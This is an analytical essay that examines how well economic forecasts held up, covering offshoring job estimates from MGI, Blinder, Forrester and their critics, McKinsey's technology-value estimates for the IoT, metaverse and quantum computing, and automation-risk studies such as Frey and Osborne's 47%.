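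### MGI's $1.14 and the Economic Policy Institute's reply

In August 2003, MGI argued that offshoring made the United States richer. It estimated that the world gained $1.45 to $1.47 of value for every dollar of US labour cost that a company moved to India, and that the United States kept $1.12 to $1.14 of it. Of the $1.14, 58 cents was the company's savings, 5 cents was extra US exports bought by Indian suppliers, and 4 cents was profits returned from US-owned operations in India. The other 47 cents was the value that laid-off workers would produce in new jobs.

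The first three items add up to 67 cents, so the United States comes out ahead only if laid-off workers produce more than 33 cents in their new jobs for each dollar of work offshored. MGI's two-cent range is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about how much they will produce. A 30% fall in the re-employment figure, from 47 cents to 33, would remove the whole gain.

The Economic Policy Institute, a liberal think tank partly funded by unions, published the main critique, Bivens's *Truth and consequences of offshoring*. Bivens objected that MGI had studied firms that had already chosen to offshore, which were likely to be the ones with the most to gain. GAO made a similar point about the Indian case study. Bivens added that the United States has to pay for its new imports with exports, and that offshoring could push down the prices of those exports by making foreign producers better at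 services the country sells abroad, such as software. Using MGI's own figures, Bivens also calculated that workers lost 11 cents on the dollar, the difference between the 58 cents the company saved and the 47 cents the workers earned afterwards.

Some of Bivens's arithmetic is also imprecise. He wrote that 95 cents of new imports would need financing, but a company that saves 58 cents pays only 42 cents abroad, so after the 5 cents of extra exports the gap is about 37 cents. And if the original dollar was all pay, workers who now earn 47 cents have lost 53 cents, not 11, which strengthens his case. MGI had shown that offshoring could raise national income while leaving the people who lost their jobs considerably worse off, but its headline figure covered only the gain in national income.

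The study was useful to opponents of regulation. An article in the International Herald Tribune cited it as evidence that protectionism would be counter-productive. The Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, paid the forecasting firm Global Insight for another study, which projected that offshoring would add 589,000 US jobs by 2008. According to Bivens, Global Insight's assumed cost saving of 40% came largely from MGI's work. Global Insight had thus applied savings at a selected group of firms to the whole industry.

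For its second study, in 2005, MGI examined eight industries that it considered representative and estimated that companies could move about 11% of the world's private-sector service jobs to developing countries within roughly five years. It distinguished this figure from the number of jobs they would actually move, and expected offshoring to grow too gradually to cause any sudden change in rich countries' labour markets.

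### Blinder's ranking of occupations

Blinder first published a figure in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, where he wrote that the eventual dimensions of offshoring "may be staggering". Sorting jobs by industry, he guessed that 42 to 56 million US jobs were potentially offshorable. He replaced this with a more careful estimate in a 2007 working paper, which became Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*

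For the new estimate, Blinder sorted 817 occupations by asking up to three questions. If the job tied the worker to a particular US location, as with child care or farming, he classed it as impossible to offshore. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the work unit. Programmers and data-entry clerks did not, so he classed their jobs as highly offshorable. If the worker did, as in a factory, he asked whether the whole unit had to be in the United States. He and a research assistant then used a government-sponsored database of what workers do to score each occupation from 0 to 100. In the database, "assisting and caring for others" has an importance of 84 for child-care workers and 4 for data-entry clerks.

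The scores only rank occupations by how easily they can be moved offshore. An occupation at 90 is easier to move than one at 45, but not twice as easy, and neither number is a probability. To turn the ranking into a count of jobs, Blinder had to choose a cut-off, and he offered three.

| Definition | Lowest score included | Jobs in 2004 | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 51 | 28.9 million | 22.2% |
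| Moderate | 37 | 33.4 million | 25.6% |
| Aggressive | 26 | 37.8 million | 29.0% |

The range of 22% to 29% therefore reflects doubt about what counts as offshorable. It estimates the share of jobs exposed to offshoring, so two people who chose opposite ends of it could still expect the same number of jobs to leave. Blinder wrote that "only a fraction" of the offshorable jobs would move, over perhaps a decade or two, and did not estimate the fraction.

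Other exposure estimates for the United States ranged from 11% to 38% of jobs. Bardhan and Kroll's, the lowest, counted only occupations that companies had begun to offshore or planned to. The highest came from J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer, who inferred how tradable a job was from how unevenly its workers were spread across the country. Kletzer's version of the method rated lawyers 96% tradable and data-entry clerks 7%. Blinder took such results as a reason to trust human judgement over a formula.

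Blinder tested his ranking of occupations in two ways. A mechanical index built from the same database had a correlation of only 0.16 with his ranking. A human resources professional also scored the occupations independently, and the correlation was 0.38 among those that both thought could move offshore. Faculty at Harvard Business School, working independently of Blinder, later had 901 students repeat the exercise in teams. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's, and they estimated that 21% to 42% of jobs were offshorable, a range three times as wide as his.

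Blinder overstated one of these results. He reported that he and the professional agreed in roughly 80% of cases on whether a job could move at all, with a kappa coefficient of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. His table shows agreement on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%, and his formula gives a kappa of 0.44 for that table. Even strong agreement between judges would show only that they share an idea of which jobs could move.

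### Replies from ITIF and Cato

*Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), answered Blinder's *Foreign Affairs* article within months. It said he was predicting that one in three American jobs would likely move overseas, and argued that he had overstated the number, "probably by a factor of 10". It argued that he had counted too many jobs as tradable, exaggerated the share of those that would move, and left out the jobs that growing service exports would create.

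In its second objection, ITIF mistakes Blinder's estimate of how many jobs could move offshore for a forecast of how many would. A tenth of 42 to 56 million is about four to six million, not far above Forrester's forecast, so the two sides may have disagreed less about actual losses than the title suggests. Blinder's popular writing made the misreading easy. In the *Washington Post* he wrote that offshoring "may pose major problems for tens of millions of American workers". That could mean that most of them would keep their jobs on worse terms, but few readers would take it that way.

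The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noticed the difference between Blinder's academic paper and his articles and interviews. It accused him of wanting a large policy response "which requires a large number", and named writers on the left and the right who had praised his speculations. It also tried to test his ranking, and found that employment rose in 18 of 22 large occupations between 2002 and 2005, and by 7.7% overall.

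Cato called these the 22 most offshorable major jobs, but Blinder's table lists the largest occupations he scored, whatever their score. One of them, a miscellaneous group of business specialists, was on his non-offshorable list, and Cato had to guess its 2002 employment. The period also ended before Blinder had published anything and coincided with the recovery from a recession. Computer programming, at the top of the ranking, lost nearly 15% of its jobs, but four other computer occupations together gained three times as many jobs as it lost.

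Advisers to Congress distinguished estimates of exposure from forecasts of job loss better, though not perfectly. In *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*, Levine (2012) warned that counts of susceptible jobs "may overstate" the number lost, because employers also consider other factors when they decide where to put work. But this wording still treats an estimate of exposure as a forecast that is too high.

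### What happened to the offshorable jobs

The best-known check on Blinder's working paper came twelve years later, in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019). Ozimek matched Blinder's scores to census data on job growth for 414 occupations over about a decade. He found no statistically significant relationship in any version of the analysis, whether or not he gave more weight to large occupations. Blinder had noted in his paper that official job projections for 2004 to 2014 also showed no relationship with his scores. He suggested that this was a reason to distrust the projections, but Ozimek's findings support them on this point.

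The share of Americans working at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated easiest to offshore. He had correctly identified jobs that people could do at a distance, but the work often moved to employees' homes rather than abroad.

Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* quotes a *New York Times* article by Ben Casselman that gives totals for Blinder's top two groups. Of the 26 highly offshorable occupations for which Ozimek had data, 15 grew and 11 shrank, with a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. The next group, which Blinder called simply offshorable, gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

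Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which runs an online marketplace for remote freelancers. His report used the company's own surveys to argue that remote work would keep growing, a conclusion that suited Upwork. But the report's main test used public employment data and published scores, so anyone can repeat it.

A more serious limitation is that job growth does not measure how many jobs moved abroad. Suppose an occupation has a million workers, demand for its services rises by 20%, and employers send 100,000 of the jobs abroad. Employment still grows by 10%, which hides the loss. The test could also miss losses on the scale that Forrester had forecast. If all 3.4 million jobs had come from the 37.8 million that Blinder called offshorable, those occupations would have lost 9% of their jobs over twelve years, or less than 1% a year. Occupations grow and shrink by more than that for other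 reasons. Ozimek's result is strong evidence against the loss of tens of millions of jobs, but it does little to show whether three million moved.

Offshoring may also have affected only the most exposed jobs. A BLS study summarised in Levine's 2012 report found that employment in 160 offshorable service occupations grew slightly faster than in services as a whole between 2001 and 2007, but jobs and pay in the 33 most exposed grew more slowly than average. Blinder found that workers in occupations scoring 86 or more earned about 14% less in 2004 than their education would predict, the only significant difference among seven groups. The net loss in Ozimek's top group fits this pattern. A straight-line comparison across 414 occupations could easily miss an effect confined to a few dozen of them. But offshoring may not be the cause, because software was replacing data-entry clerks over the same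 years, and tests of automation-risk scores have the same problem.

### Whether official data can score the forecast

Forrester's forecast is hard to check, even though it named a quantity and a year, because it gave no criteria for judging whether it came true and GAO found that offshoring had no commonly accepted definition. For example, if a bank opens a call centre in Manila and keeps all its American staff, a union may count the new jobs as lost to the United States even though the bank will not.

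*Federal study puts outsourcing under scrutiny* (Dudley, 2004) reports that Seattle-area legislators had requested GAO's review on behalf of technology and aerospace unions. The most direct evidence the review found was a BLS survey of mass layoffs, in which employers attributed 13,000 of 1.5 million layoffs in 2003 to moving work overseas. *Restructuring information technology* (Bednarzik, 2005) reports about 41,000 layoffs in the first nine months of 2004 in which employers had moved the work. In 26% of these, or about 10,600, the work went to another country, which is a yearly rate of 14,000. Forrester's totals imply 225,000 jobs lost in 2004, about sixteen times that rate.

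This comparison cannot refute Forrester's forecast, because the survey covered only employers with at least 50 staff that laid off at least 50 people at about the same time. It missed small firms, gradual cuts and jobs that companies created abroad instead of at home. By the third quarter of 2012, it recorded fewer than 20 layoffs nationwide due to work moving abroad. BLS ended the survey in 2013 after budget cuts, two years before the forecast period ended.

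Trade statistics are also hard to use. US imports of business, professional and technical services rose from $21.2 billion in 1997 to $37.5 billion in 2002, but the data do not show which of those services Americans used to provide. Bivens told Geewax that he did not believe official figures showing that imports of computer services from countries like India fell between 2001 and 2002.

Indirect estimates give some support to the early years of Forrester's projection. Charles Schultze of the Brookings Institution used import flows to estimate that offshoring eliminated 52,000 to 72,000 US jobs a year between 2000 and 2003. Jagdish Bhagwati and two other economists used job growth in India, Ireland and the Philippines to estimate about 65,000 a year. Forrester's figures, from about 100,000 jobs in 2000 to 315,000 in 2003, imply 72,000 a year. To reach 3.4 million, however, the rate had to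 rise to 340,000 a year after 2010, and the agreement through 2003 is not evidence that it did. Extending Schultze's method to 2015 would produce an estimate that depends heavily on how many US jobs each dollar of imports is assumed to replace.

Ozimek's data also end before the largest change in remote work, between 2019 and 2021, when the share of Americans working mainly from home roughly tripled. Employers who have learned to manage a programmer at home in Ohio may find it easier to hire one in Bangalore, or they may prefer a colleague who shares their working hours and can visit the office. Repeating Ozimek's comparison with newer data would not show whether remote work increased offshoring, because it would still miss jobs that moved abroad while an occupation grew. AI tools now do some of the same programming and customer-service work, so falling employment in those jobs would not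 be clear evidence of offshoring either. A better test would follow individual companies and compare their hiring at home and abroad before and after they adopted remote work.

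## Estimates of the potential value of new technologies, 2013–2021

In May 2013, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies* estimated the potential economic impact of twelve technologies at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year in 2025. World GDP was about $77 trillion in 2013. No statistical office measures potential economic impact, whereas offshoring forecasts had estimated numbers of jobs, even though forecasters disagreed about what counted as a lost job.

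### How MGI reached $14–33 trillion

The McKinsey Global Institute's *Are you ready for the second machine age?*, an article first published on the opinion site Project Syndicate, describes how researchers narrowed a list of more than 100 technologies to twelve. They looked for technologies that were advancing quickly, could reach many people or industries, had a lot of money at stake and might overturn existing businesses. The final twelve included the mobile internet, cloud computing, the automation of knowledge work, genomics, energy storage, robots and self-driving vehicles.

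Selecting the technologies that look most valuable tends to push the total up. If an analyst estimates the value of 100 technologies, each with some error, and keeps the twelve with the highest estimates, those twelve will probably include more overestimates than underestimates.

For each technology, MGI listed the main uses and estimated what each could be worth in 2025. It included consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. If a driver would pay $60 a year for a free navigation app, the app produces $60 of consumer surplus a year, none of which appears in GDP. MGI expected consumers to receive much of the value, in many cases a large majority. The $14–33 trillion is therefore not a forecast of economic growth or sales.

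MGI described the estimate as "neither predictive nor comprehensive" and warned that the figures were not "risk- or probability-adjusted". The range was therefore a scenario, and the actual value could be lower than its low figure if adoption was slower than the slowest speed MGI had assumed.

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) subtitled the report "Advances that will transform life, business, and the global economy". In the Project Syndicate article, MGI wrote that the annual impact "will reach $14-33 trillion by 2025", which is a forecast. The full report put the mobile internet's impact at $3.7 trillion to $10.8 trillion, but the article mentioned only a projected $10 trillion, close to the top of that range. Later in the article, MGI reminded executives that the economic potential "is exactly that – potential".

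Journalists also dropped the qualifications. MGI had warned that its estimates were not a ranking, because it had not estimated the value of every use of every technology. TechTarget's *McKinsey declares mobile Internet the most disruptive technology* ranked them in its headline anyway. Fortune (2015), summarising a later book by three McKinsey directors, presented as a prediction their view that the price of lithium-ion batteries might fall by a third within a decade. Prices fell by more than two thirds, so such estimates can also be far too cautious.

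### The Internet of Things, estimated three times

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of sensors and machines that computers monitor or control over a network, such as smart thermostats and factory equipment with wear sensors. In 2013, MGI estimated that it could be worth $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion a year in 2025. In 2015, a longer MGI study that covered more uses raised the range to $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion.

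In *The Internet of Things*, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) returned to the 2015 figures, estimated how much of the value had appeared by 2020, and printed the old and new numbers side by side. Publishers of range estimates rarely revisit their figures in this way.

They kept the 2015 method, which combines three inputs for each of more than 100 uses. Scale is the size of the activity the use could affect. Adoption is the share of potential users who have taken it up beyond a pilot project, and impact is how much it changes their costs or revenue. Suppose manufacturers spend $1 trillion a year on maintenance, 20% to 50% of them adopt sensors that predict breakdowns, and the sensors cut the adopters' maintenance costs by 10% to 25%. The saving is then between $20 billion and $125 billion. The high end of each input range is 2.5 times the low end, so the highest estimate is more than six times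 the lowest.

| Year of estimate | Value in 2020 ($ trillion) | Value in 2025 ($ trillion) | Value in 2030 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 2.7–6.2 | – |
| 2015 | 1.1–3.6 | 3.9–11.1 | – |
| 2021 | 0.74–1.6 | 2.8–6.3 | 5.5–12.6 |

McKinsey cut the low figure for 2025 by 28% and the high figure by 44%, which returned the range almost exactly to MGI's 2013 estimate. The match may be a coincidence, because the 2013 estimate covered fewer uses, but McKinsey's own review still reversed the 2015 increase.

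The summary of the 2021 report presents the original estimate for 2020 more favorably than the detailed figures do. It states that the value captured by the end of 2020 was $1.6 trillion, in the lower end of the 2015 range. But $1.6 trillion is the top of the new estimate for 2020, which goes down to $0.74 trillion, and at one point the text gives $1.3 trillion instead. About two fifths of the new range lies below the lowest figure that MGI had published in 2015. The 2015 range has an interval score of 2.5 if the true value was $1.6 trillion, which is inside the range, and 6.1 at 80% coverage if it was $0.74 trillion, which is below it.

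The totals also hide larger errors in the nine settings, or kinds of place, into which McKinsey divided the IoT.

| Setting | 2015 estimate for 2020 ($ billion) | 2021 estimate for 2020 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 350–1,075 | 140–360 |
| Human health | 60–540 | 120–280 |
| Work sites | 100–180 | 40–130 |
| Cities | 120–730 | 160–290 |
| Retail | 90–250 | 50–110 |
| Outside (between cities) | 160–240 | 50–100 |
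| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 |
| Offices | 20–50 | 10–40 |

For vehicles and for the spaces between cities, the new high estimate is below the old low estimate. The two ranges for factories barely overlap. The new range falls entirely inside the old one only for health and cities. Homes did better than expected, partly because adoption of robotic vacuum cleaners and similar devices rose from 3% to 10% in developed countries.

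McKinsey added up the low figures for the nine settings to get its low total and the high figures to get its high total, so the range runs from every setting disappointing to every setting doing well. If the surprises in the nine settings had been independent, they would have partly cancelled out, and the total would probably have been near the middle of the 2015 range. It was in the bottom fifth at best, because the results in most settings were off in the same direction.

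Chui and colleagues attribute 75% of the cut in the high figure for 2025 to slow adoption and 25% to smaller benefits per user, while changes in oil prices and economic growth made little difference. The technology mostly worked, but 70% of manufacturers had been unable to extend it beyond pilot projects, and hospitals and shops also adopted it more slowly than MGI had assumed. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of innovations was also less accurate about adoption than about engineering.

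McKinsey was no more cautious about growth after the review. In the 2015 study, estimated value slightly more than triples between 2020 and 2025. In the 2021 study, it starts from a lower level but almost quadruples over the same five years, then doubles by 2030. The 2021 study's high figure for 2030, $12.6 trillion, is above the $11.1 trillion that MGI had thought possible by 2025.

The 2021 study names a condition that readers can watch for: interoperability, meaning that devices and software from different makers work together. Up to 74% of the high figure for 2030 depends on it, compared with about 25% of the low figure. Without interoperability, the high figure would fall to about $3.3 trillion and the low one to about $4.1 trillion, so the high scenario would be worth less than the low one. This is closer to what Shell's planners wanted from a scenario than a pair of numbers alone,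 because it identifies a cause.

The study is weak as an audit because nobody measured the outcome. Experts judged adoption and impact for 2020 the same way they did for 2025 and 2030, so the study compares a newer opinion with an older one. Chui had co-written both earlier reports, and Patel and Collins led McKinsey's IoT advisory work. Official statistics cannot supply the missing measurement, because they leave out consumer surplus and do not separate savings due to sensors from other savings. Still, a firm that sells advice on the IoT has more reason to overstate the value users have gained from it than to understate it, so the finding that MGI overestimated is believable, and the true shortfall may be larger.

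### The metaverse and quantum computing

McKinsey handled two later estimates differently. In June 2022, McKinsey (2022) announced a "preliminary forecast" that the metaverse could grow to as much as $5 trillion in value by 2030. The metaverse is a loose name for shared three-dimensional online spaces, which people often enter with a headset. E-commerce made up $2.6 trillion of the $5 trillion. The full report gave a range of $4 trillion to $5 trillion, but the press release gave only the higher figure.

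That range was narrow, with a high figure only 25% above the low one. In MGI's 2015 range for the IoT, a much more established technology, the high figure was nearly three times the low one. McKinsey's partners also sounded confident. Mondaq's *120 billion invested in the metaverse in the first 5 months* quotes Eric Hazan, a senior partner, as expecting the metaverse's value "to rise exponentially". In November 2022, McKinsey presented the $5 trillion figure to a statistics forum at the International Monetary Fund, in slides titled *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022) and subtitled "Separating 'hype' from reality".

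The forecast period has four years left, but progress so far has been poor. Meta, which renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021, earned only about $2 billion a year in revenue from its headset division between 2021 and 2024. McKinsey's estimate included many things other than headsets, so this revenue does not refute it. The broad definition would also let a defender in 2030 count a good deal of ordinary online shopping as metaverse commerce.

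In October 2026, McKinsey's web page on the metaverse still offered "up to $5 trillion in value by 2030" and showed no revision. Its newest dated article was from June 2023. In PostQuantum's essay *The Last Unregulated Forecast*, the quantum consultant Marin Ivezic argues that McKinsey never reconciled the figure with events and left it in place after enthusiasm had faded.

McKinsey has updated its estimates for quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to perform some calculations that are impractical on ordinary computers. Its *Quantum technology sees record investments, progress on talent gap* (2023) put the potential gain for four industries at up to $1.3 trillion by 2035. *Steady progress in approaching the quantum advantage* (2024) put it at up to $2 trillion, again for four industries. McKinsey (2026) gives a range of $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion, the low end of which equals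 the 2023 maximum.

McKinsey's summary of the 2026 edition calls this an "updated analysis" and gives no reason for the increase. The estimate probably rose partly because it now covers more industries. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026), the full slide deck, adds up ranges for seven groups of industries. Chemicals, finance and pharmaceuticals, which the earlier editions also covered, account for at most $1.8 trillion of the $2.7 trillion. For the same industries, the estimate may hardly have changed since 2024.

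The same summary does explain a smaller revision, in one sentence. In 2025 McKinsey expected sales of quantum computing hardware, software and services to reach $28 billion to $72 billion by 2035. It later raised the low figure to $43 billion because more companies had become willing to pay.

McKinsey changed its estimate for finance from $394 billion to $700 billion in the 2023 edition to a range of $400 billion to $600 billion in June 2025 and, according to PostQuantum, did not explain why. McKinsey's *Quantum communication and computing*, written for bankers, repeats the newer range. Readers do not always notice such updates. In July 2025, a month after McKinsey published the lower figure, Agarwal (2025), in *WEF*, reported that the World Economic Forum was using another McKinsey figure, up to $622 billion.

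In PostQuantum's *McKinsey’s $600 Billion Quantum Finance Number Doesn’t Add Up. Literally*, Ivezic also tried to reproduce the finance range. McKinsey's slide gives the expected size of seven parts of the industry in 2035, the percentage by which quantum computing could improve each, and the share of each that it would affect. For corporate banking, $3,500 billion multiplied by 3.5% to 5.5% gives $122.5 billion to $192.5 billion, which matches the $120 billion to $190 billion on the slide. The seven parts total $391 billion to $605 billion.

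The calculation does not use the affected shares. Multiplying by them, for example by 50% for corporate banking, reduces the total to between $175 billion and $270 billion. McKinsey may already have allowed for them in the improvement percentages, as Ivezic acknowledges, but this is not clear from the slide. According to a footnote, the improvements come from quantum computing and AI combined, and McKinsey does not divide the value between the two.

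The finance estimate is also hard to reconcile with the hardware described in the same McKinsey deck. Researchers linked to Goldman Sachs calculated that a quantum computer would need about 4,700 logical qubits, its error-corrected units of memory, to beat ordinary computers at pricing certain financial contracts. McKinsey's survey of manufacturers found that most were aiming for 100 to 200 by around 2030. Manufacturers could build enough by 2035, and researchers have already reduced the number required, but a reader cannot tell whether McKinsey assumed that manufacturers would succeed.

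Ivezic's firm competes with McKinsey for clients and gains if banks distrust McKinsey. But anyone can check the multiplication using McKinsey's slide, so his commercial interest matters little to that part of the criticism.

### Commercial incentives and the reply

McKinsey sells consulting services for the technologies whose value it estimates. The 2021 IoT report opens by describing the firm's IoT practice, which had served more than 350 large clients. The metaverse page ends with an invitation to contact the metaverse team. In its 2026 summary, McKinsey warned that innovative companies "can no longer afford to wait and see" about quantum computing, but later conceded that the near-term return on investment "remains difficult to quantify".

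The warning does not follow from the range. Even if quantum computing creates $2.7 trillion of value, a company may do better by waiting until the machines are cheaper and others have made the early mistakes. Competition may also pass most of the value to customers, as MGI expected for many of its twelve technologies. A large total shows that a technology matters to the economy, but not what a company deciding whether to hire advisers would gain by acting now.

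Disappointing results can also help consultancies sell their services. Chui and colleagues found that the IoT's technology was good enough and that the main obstacles included poor change management, talent shortages and systems that did not work together. Companies hire consultants to solve such problems. The finding may well be correct, but it needs confirmation from a source that does not sell consulting.

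All of this can happen without dishonesty. People who choose to work on a technology tend to believe in it, and more than 400 people at McKinsey contributed to the 2021 study. If the experts who estimate adoption also help clients adopt the technology, they will mostly meet companies that are already interested.

Sociologists have argued more broadly that the accuracy of such estimates matters less than what people can do with them. In *The Business of Expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) used the term "promissory organisations" for firms such as Gartner that produce and sell expectations about technology. Beckert (2016) argued in *Imagined Futures* that investors who cannot calculate the future act on shared stories about it, and that these stories help coordinate their decisions.

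PostQuantum applies similar reasoning to consultancy figures. Once every bank knows that every other bank has seen the same slide, they can all plan around its number, whether or not they believe it. A manager is also safer citing that number than offering a private judgement, because if the number proves wrong, everyone else was wrong too. This would explain why companies keep using estimates that nobody checks.

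The evidence that such figures direct investment is much weaker than the theory. Much of the investment in the metaverse came before McKinsey's estimate of its value. McKinsey counted about $120 billion of investment in the first five months of 2022, including Microsoft's $69 billion bid for the games company Activision Blizzard, and published its $5 trillion estimate in June. The estimate cannot have caused those investments, though it may have reassured the investors. MGI's original list of more than 100 technologies would allow a better test. If MGI's estimates affect investment, then investment in the twelve technologies it chose should have grown faster after May 2013 than investment in those that narrowly missed selection.

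McKinsey has a reasonable reply to the charge of advocacy. Its partners fund MGI, and no client commissions MGI's reports. Chui and colleagues declared the same independence for the 2021 study. McKinsey describes its methods in the reports and states that the figures are potentials. MGI's estimates have also been both too high and too low, as the battery example shows. McKinsey even published a table showing that its old high figure for 2020 was more than double the new one, which a firm interested only in hype would be unlikely to do.

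The reply is true, and the funding arrangement does prevent a single client from dictating a number. But the firm still has its own interest, because the partners who pay for the research also earn the advisory fees. The arrangement also does not cover the metaverse and quantum estimates, which McKinsey published under its own name rather than MGI's.

The 2021 IoT study explains its three inputs, but outsiders could not repeat the calculation without the experts' adoption and impact figures for every use. McKinsey publishes warnings about its estimates, but its headlines for the metaverse and quantum computing used the top of the range. Most percentages in the IoT study also refer to the high scenario unless a note says otherwise.

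McKinsey's commercial interest is clearest in which figures it promotes and in the advice it attaches to them. It is less clear that this interest biased the calculations, because overestimating how fast customers will adopt a technology is a common mistake that forecasters with nothing to sell also make.

### Audits of consultancy forecasts as a class

One firm's review of one technology is weak evidence about consultancies in general. PostQuantum points out that weather forecasters routinely score their predictions and commercial services rank stock analysts by accuracy, but nobody does the same for the ten-year estimates of McKinsey, Gartner and their competitors.

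*The Unvalidated Oracle*, an executive brief self-published on the research repository Zenodo, claims to fill the gap. It compares forecasts that McKinsey, BCG, Bain and Gartner made between 2005 and 2015 with outcomes from 2020 to 2025. It reports a hit rate of 25%, calls this "indistinguishable from random chance", and attributes more than $100 billion of wasted capital to the forecasts.

The published description omits the number of forecasts, how the auditors chose them and what counted as a hit. Without the first two, readers cannot rule out that the 25% is almost entirely a result of selection. Suppose the firms made 200 forecasts and 120 came true, a success rate of 60%. An auditor who collects 20 by searching for famous failures could easily find 15 misses and report 25%. Even if the 20 were chosen at random, five hits would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%.

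The comparison with chance is also meaningless without a scoring rule. Random guessing scores an average of 25% on a test with four equally likely answers per question, but a forecast of the price of solar panels has no fixed set of answers, so whether it counts as correct depends on how close to the actual price it has to be. The widely differing success rates in studies of older technology forecasts illustrate this.

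The brief's IoT comparison shows how much the choice of outcome matters. It compares MGI's $11.1 trillion with $600 billion of industry revenue and reports a gap of 97%. But MGI was estimating benefits to users, including consumer surplus, and had stated that its figures did not represent sales. The $11.1 trillion was also only the top of MGI's range, and the gap between the two figures is about 95%, not 97%.

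Some of the listed misses are probably real. The brief reports that consultants expected solar power to cost $1.60 per watt when the actual cost was $0.30, and expected millions of hydrogen cars when fewer than 30,000 appeared. It suggests that consultants underestimate products that factories can mass-produce and overestimate those that need new infrastructure. This idea is worth testing, but the test would have to use forecasts chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. The brief also makes a sales pitch, recommending that investors spend $100,000 to $500,000 on independent checks and promising a return of 100 to 5,000 times the cost.

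A sound audit would start with a complete list, from the chosen firms' own archives, of the dated, numerical forecasts they issued in a given period. The auditors would fix the outcome data and the scoring rule before looking at any results. They would score ranges by width as well as by misses, and compare each forecast with a simple extrapolation of the trend at the time, since a firm that does no better than the extrapolation has added little. Judges who did not know which firm had made a forecast would settle doubtful cases.

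Such an audit could cover prices, sales and numbers of cars, but not MGI's $14–33 trillion, because MGI attached no probability to the range and nobody collects the data that would show whether it was right. The audit would therefore miss estimates of this kind, which attract the most attention, unless it scored them against revenue and so repeated the brief's mistake.

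## Estimates of jobs lost to robots and automation, 2013–2026

Governments count jobs by occupation, so economists can test estimates of jobs lost to machines more directly than estimates of potential value. Tests of the job estimates made in the 2010s found that occupations researchers had rated easy to automate grew more slowly than others, but the mass losses that many readers expected did not appear. Those tests end before generative AI, and the most quoted estimate, MGI's 400 million to 800 million displaced workers, runs to 2030.

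### Frey and Osborne's 47% and the OECD's lower figures

In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. They wrote that machines might be able to do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two". The 47% is an estimate of exposure, since they said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take.

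Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They then took nine ratings for each occupation from the database that Blinder had used to study offshoring. The ratings covered dexterity, creativity and social skills, which they considered the main obstacles to automation. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They counted every job in an occupation above 70% as high risk.

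The model assigned a 99% probability that telemarketing belonged with the occupations labelled automatable, but gave no timeframe. Many readers took the figure as the chance that a telemarketer would lose their job.

The method also treats everyone in an occupation alike. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) challenged this in the OECD working paper *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, using a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of the clerks in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When Arntz and colleagues estimated the risk for each worker separately, the share of workers at high risk fell to 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

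Much of that fall can come from the 70% cut-off. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average automation probability of 75%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high risk. If a survey shows that 40 of them have a 90% probability and the other 60 have a 65% probability, the average is still 75%, but only 40 are above the cut-off.

Frey and Osborne replied that the 9% estimate relied partly on workers' characteristics, such as education and income, which do not affect what a machine can do. A second OECD paper, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), avoided this problem by predicting risk from tasks alone. It returned to the 70 labelled occupations and matched them to workers in a large Canadian sample. Across 32 countries, 14% of jobs had a risk of automation above 70%, and another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, so a newspaper could have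 reported the result as either 14% or 46%.

All three estimates rely on the same 70 labels and would be wrong if those labels were wrong. The gap between 9% and 47% comes from different methods of counting rather than new evidence about machines.

### Robot forecasts from MGI, BCG and Forrester

MGI's *Disruptive technologies*, also from 2013, estimated in its chapter on advanced robotics that robots could be worth $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year in 2025. Factories and commercial services accounted for $0.7 trillion to $1.4 trillion of this and household robots for $0.2 trillion to $0.5 trillion. The largest part, $0.8 trillion to $2.6 trillion, came from health, including robotic surgery, artificial limbs and exoskeletons (powered frames that help people walk).

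The year 2025 has passed, and nobody has measured this value. For exoskeletons, sales give a rough idea of it. Two of the best-known makers, Lifeward and Ekso Bionics, had combined revenue of less than $50 million in 2024. Even at $100 of benefit to users per dollar of sales, the total would have been under $5 billion. Surgical robots have sold much better, but MGI's health estimate depended heavily on devices that few people own.

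Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a rival of McKinsey, published a forecast that is easier to check. In February 2015 it predicted that growth in investment in industrial robots would rise from 2–3% a year to around 10% over the next decade. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, factories installed about 221,000 robots in 2014 and 542,000 in 2024, an increase of 9.4% a year. The number in operation grew by about 12% a year, from 1.5 million to 4.7 million. BCG's forecast was close to right, and far more accurate than assuming the earlier trend would continue.

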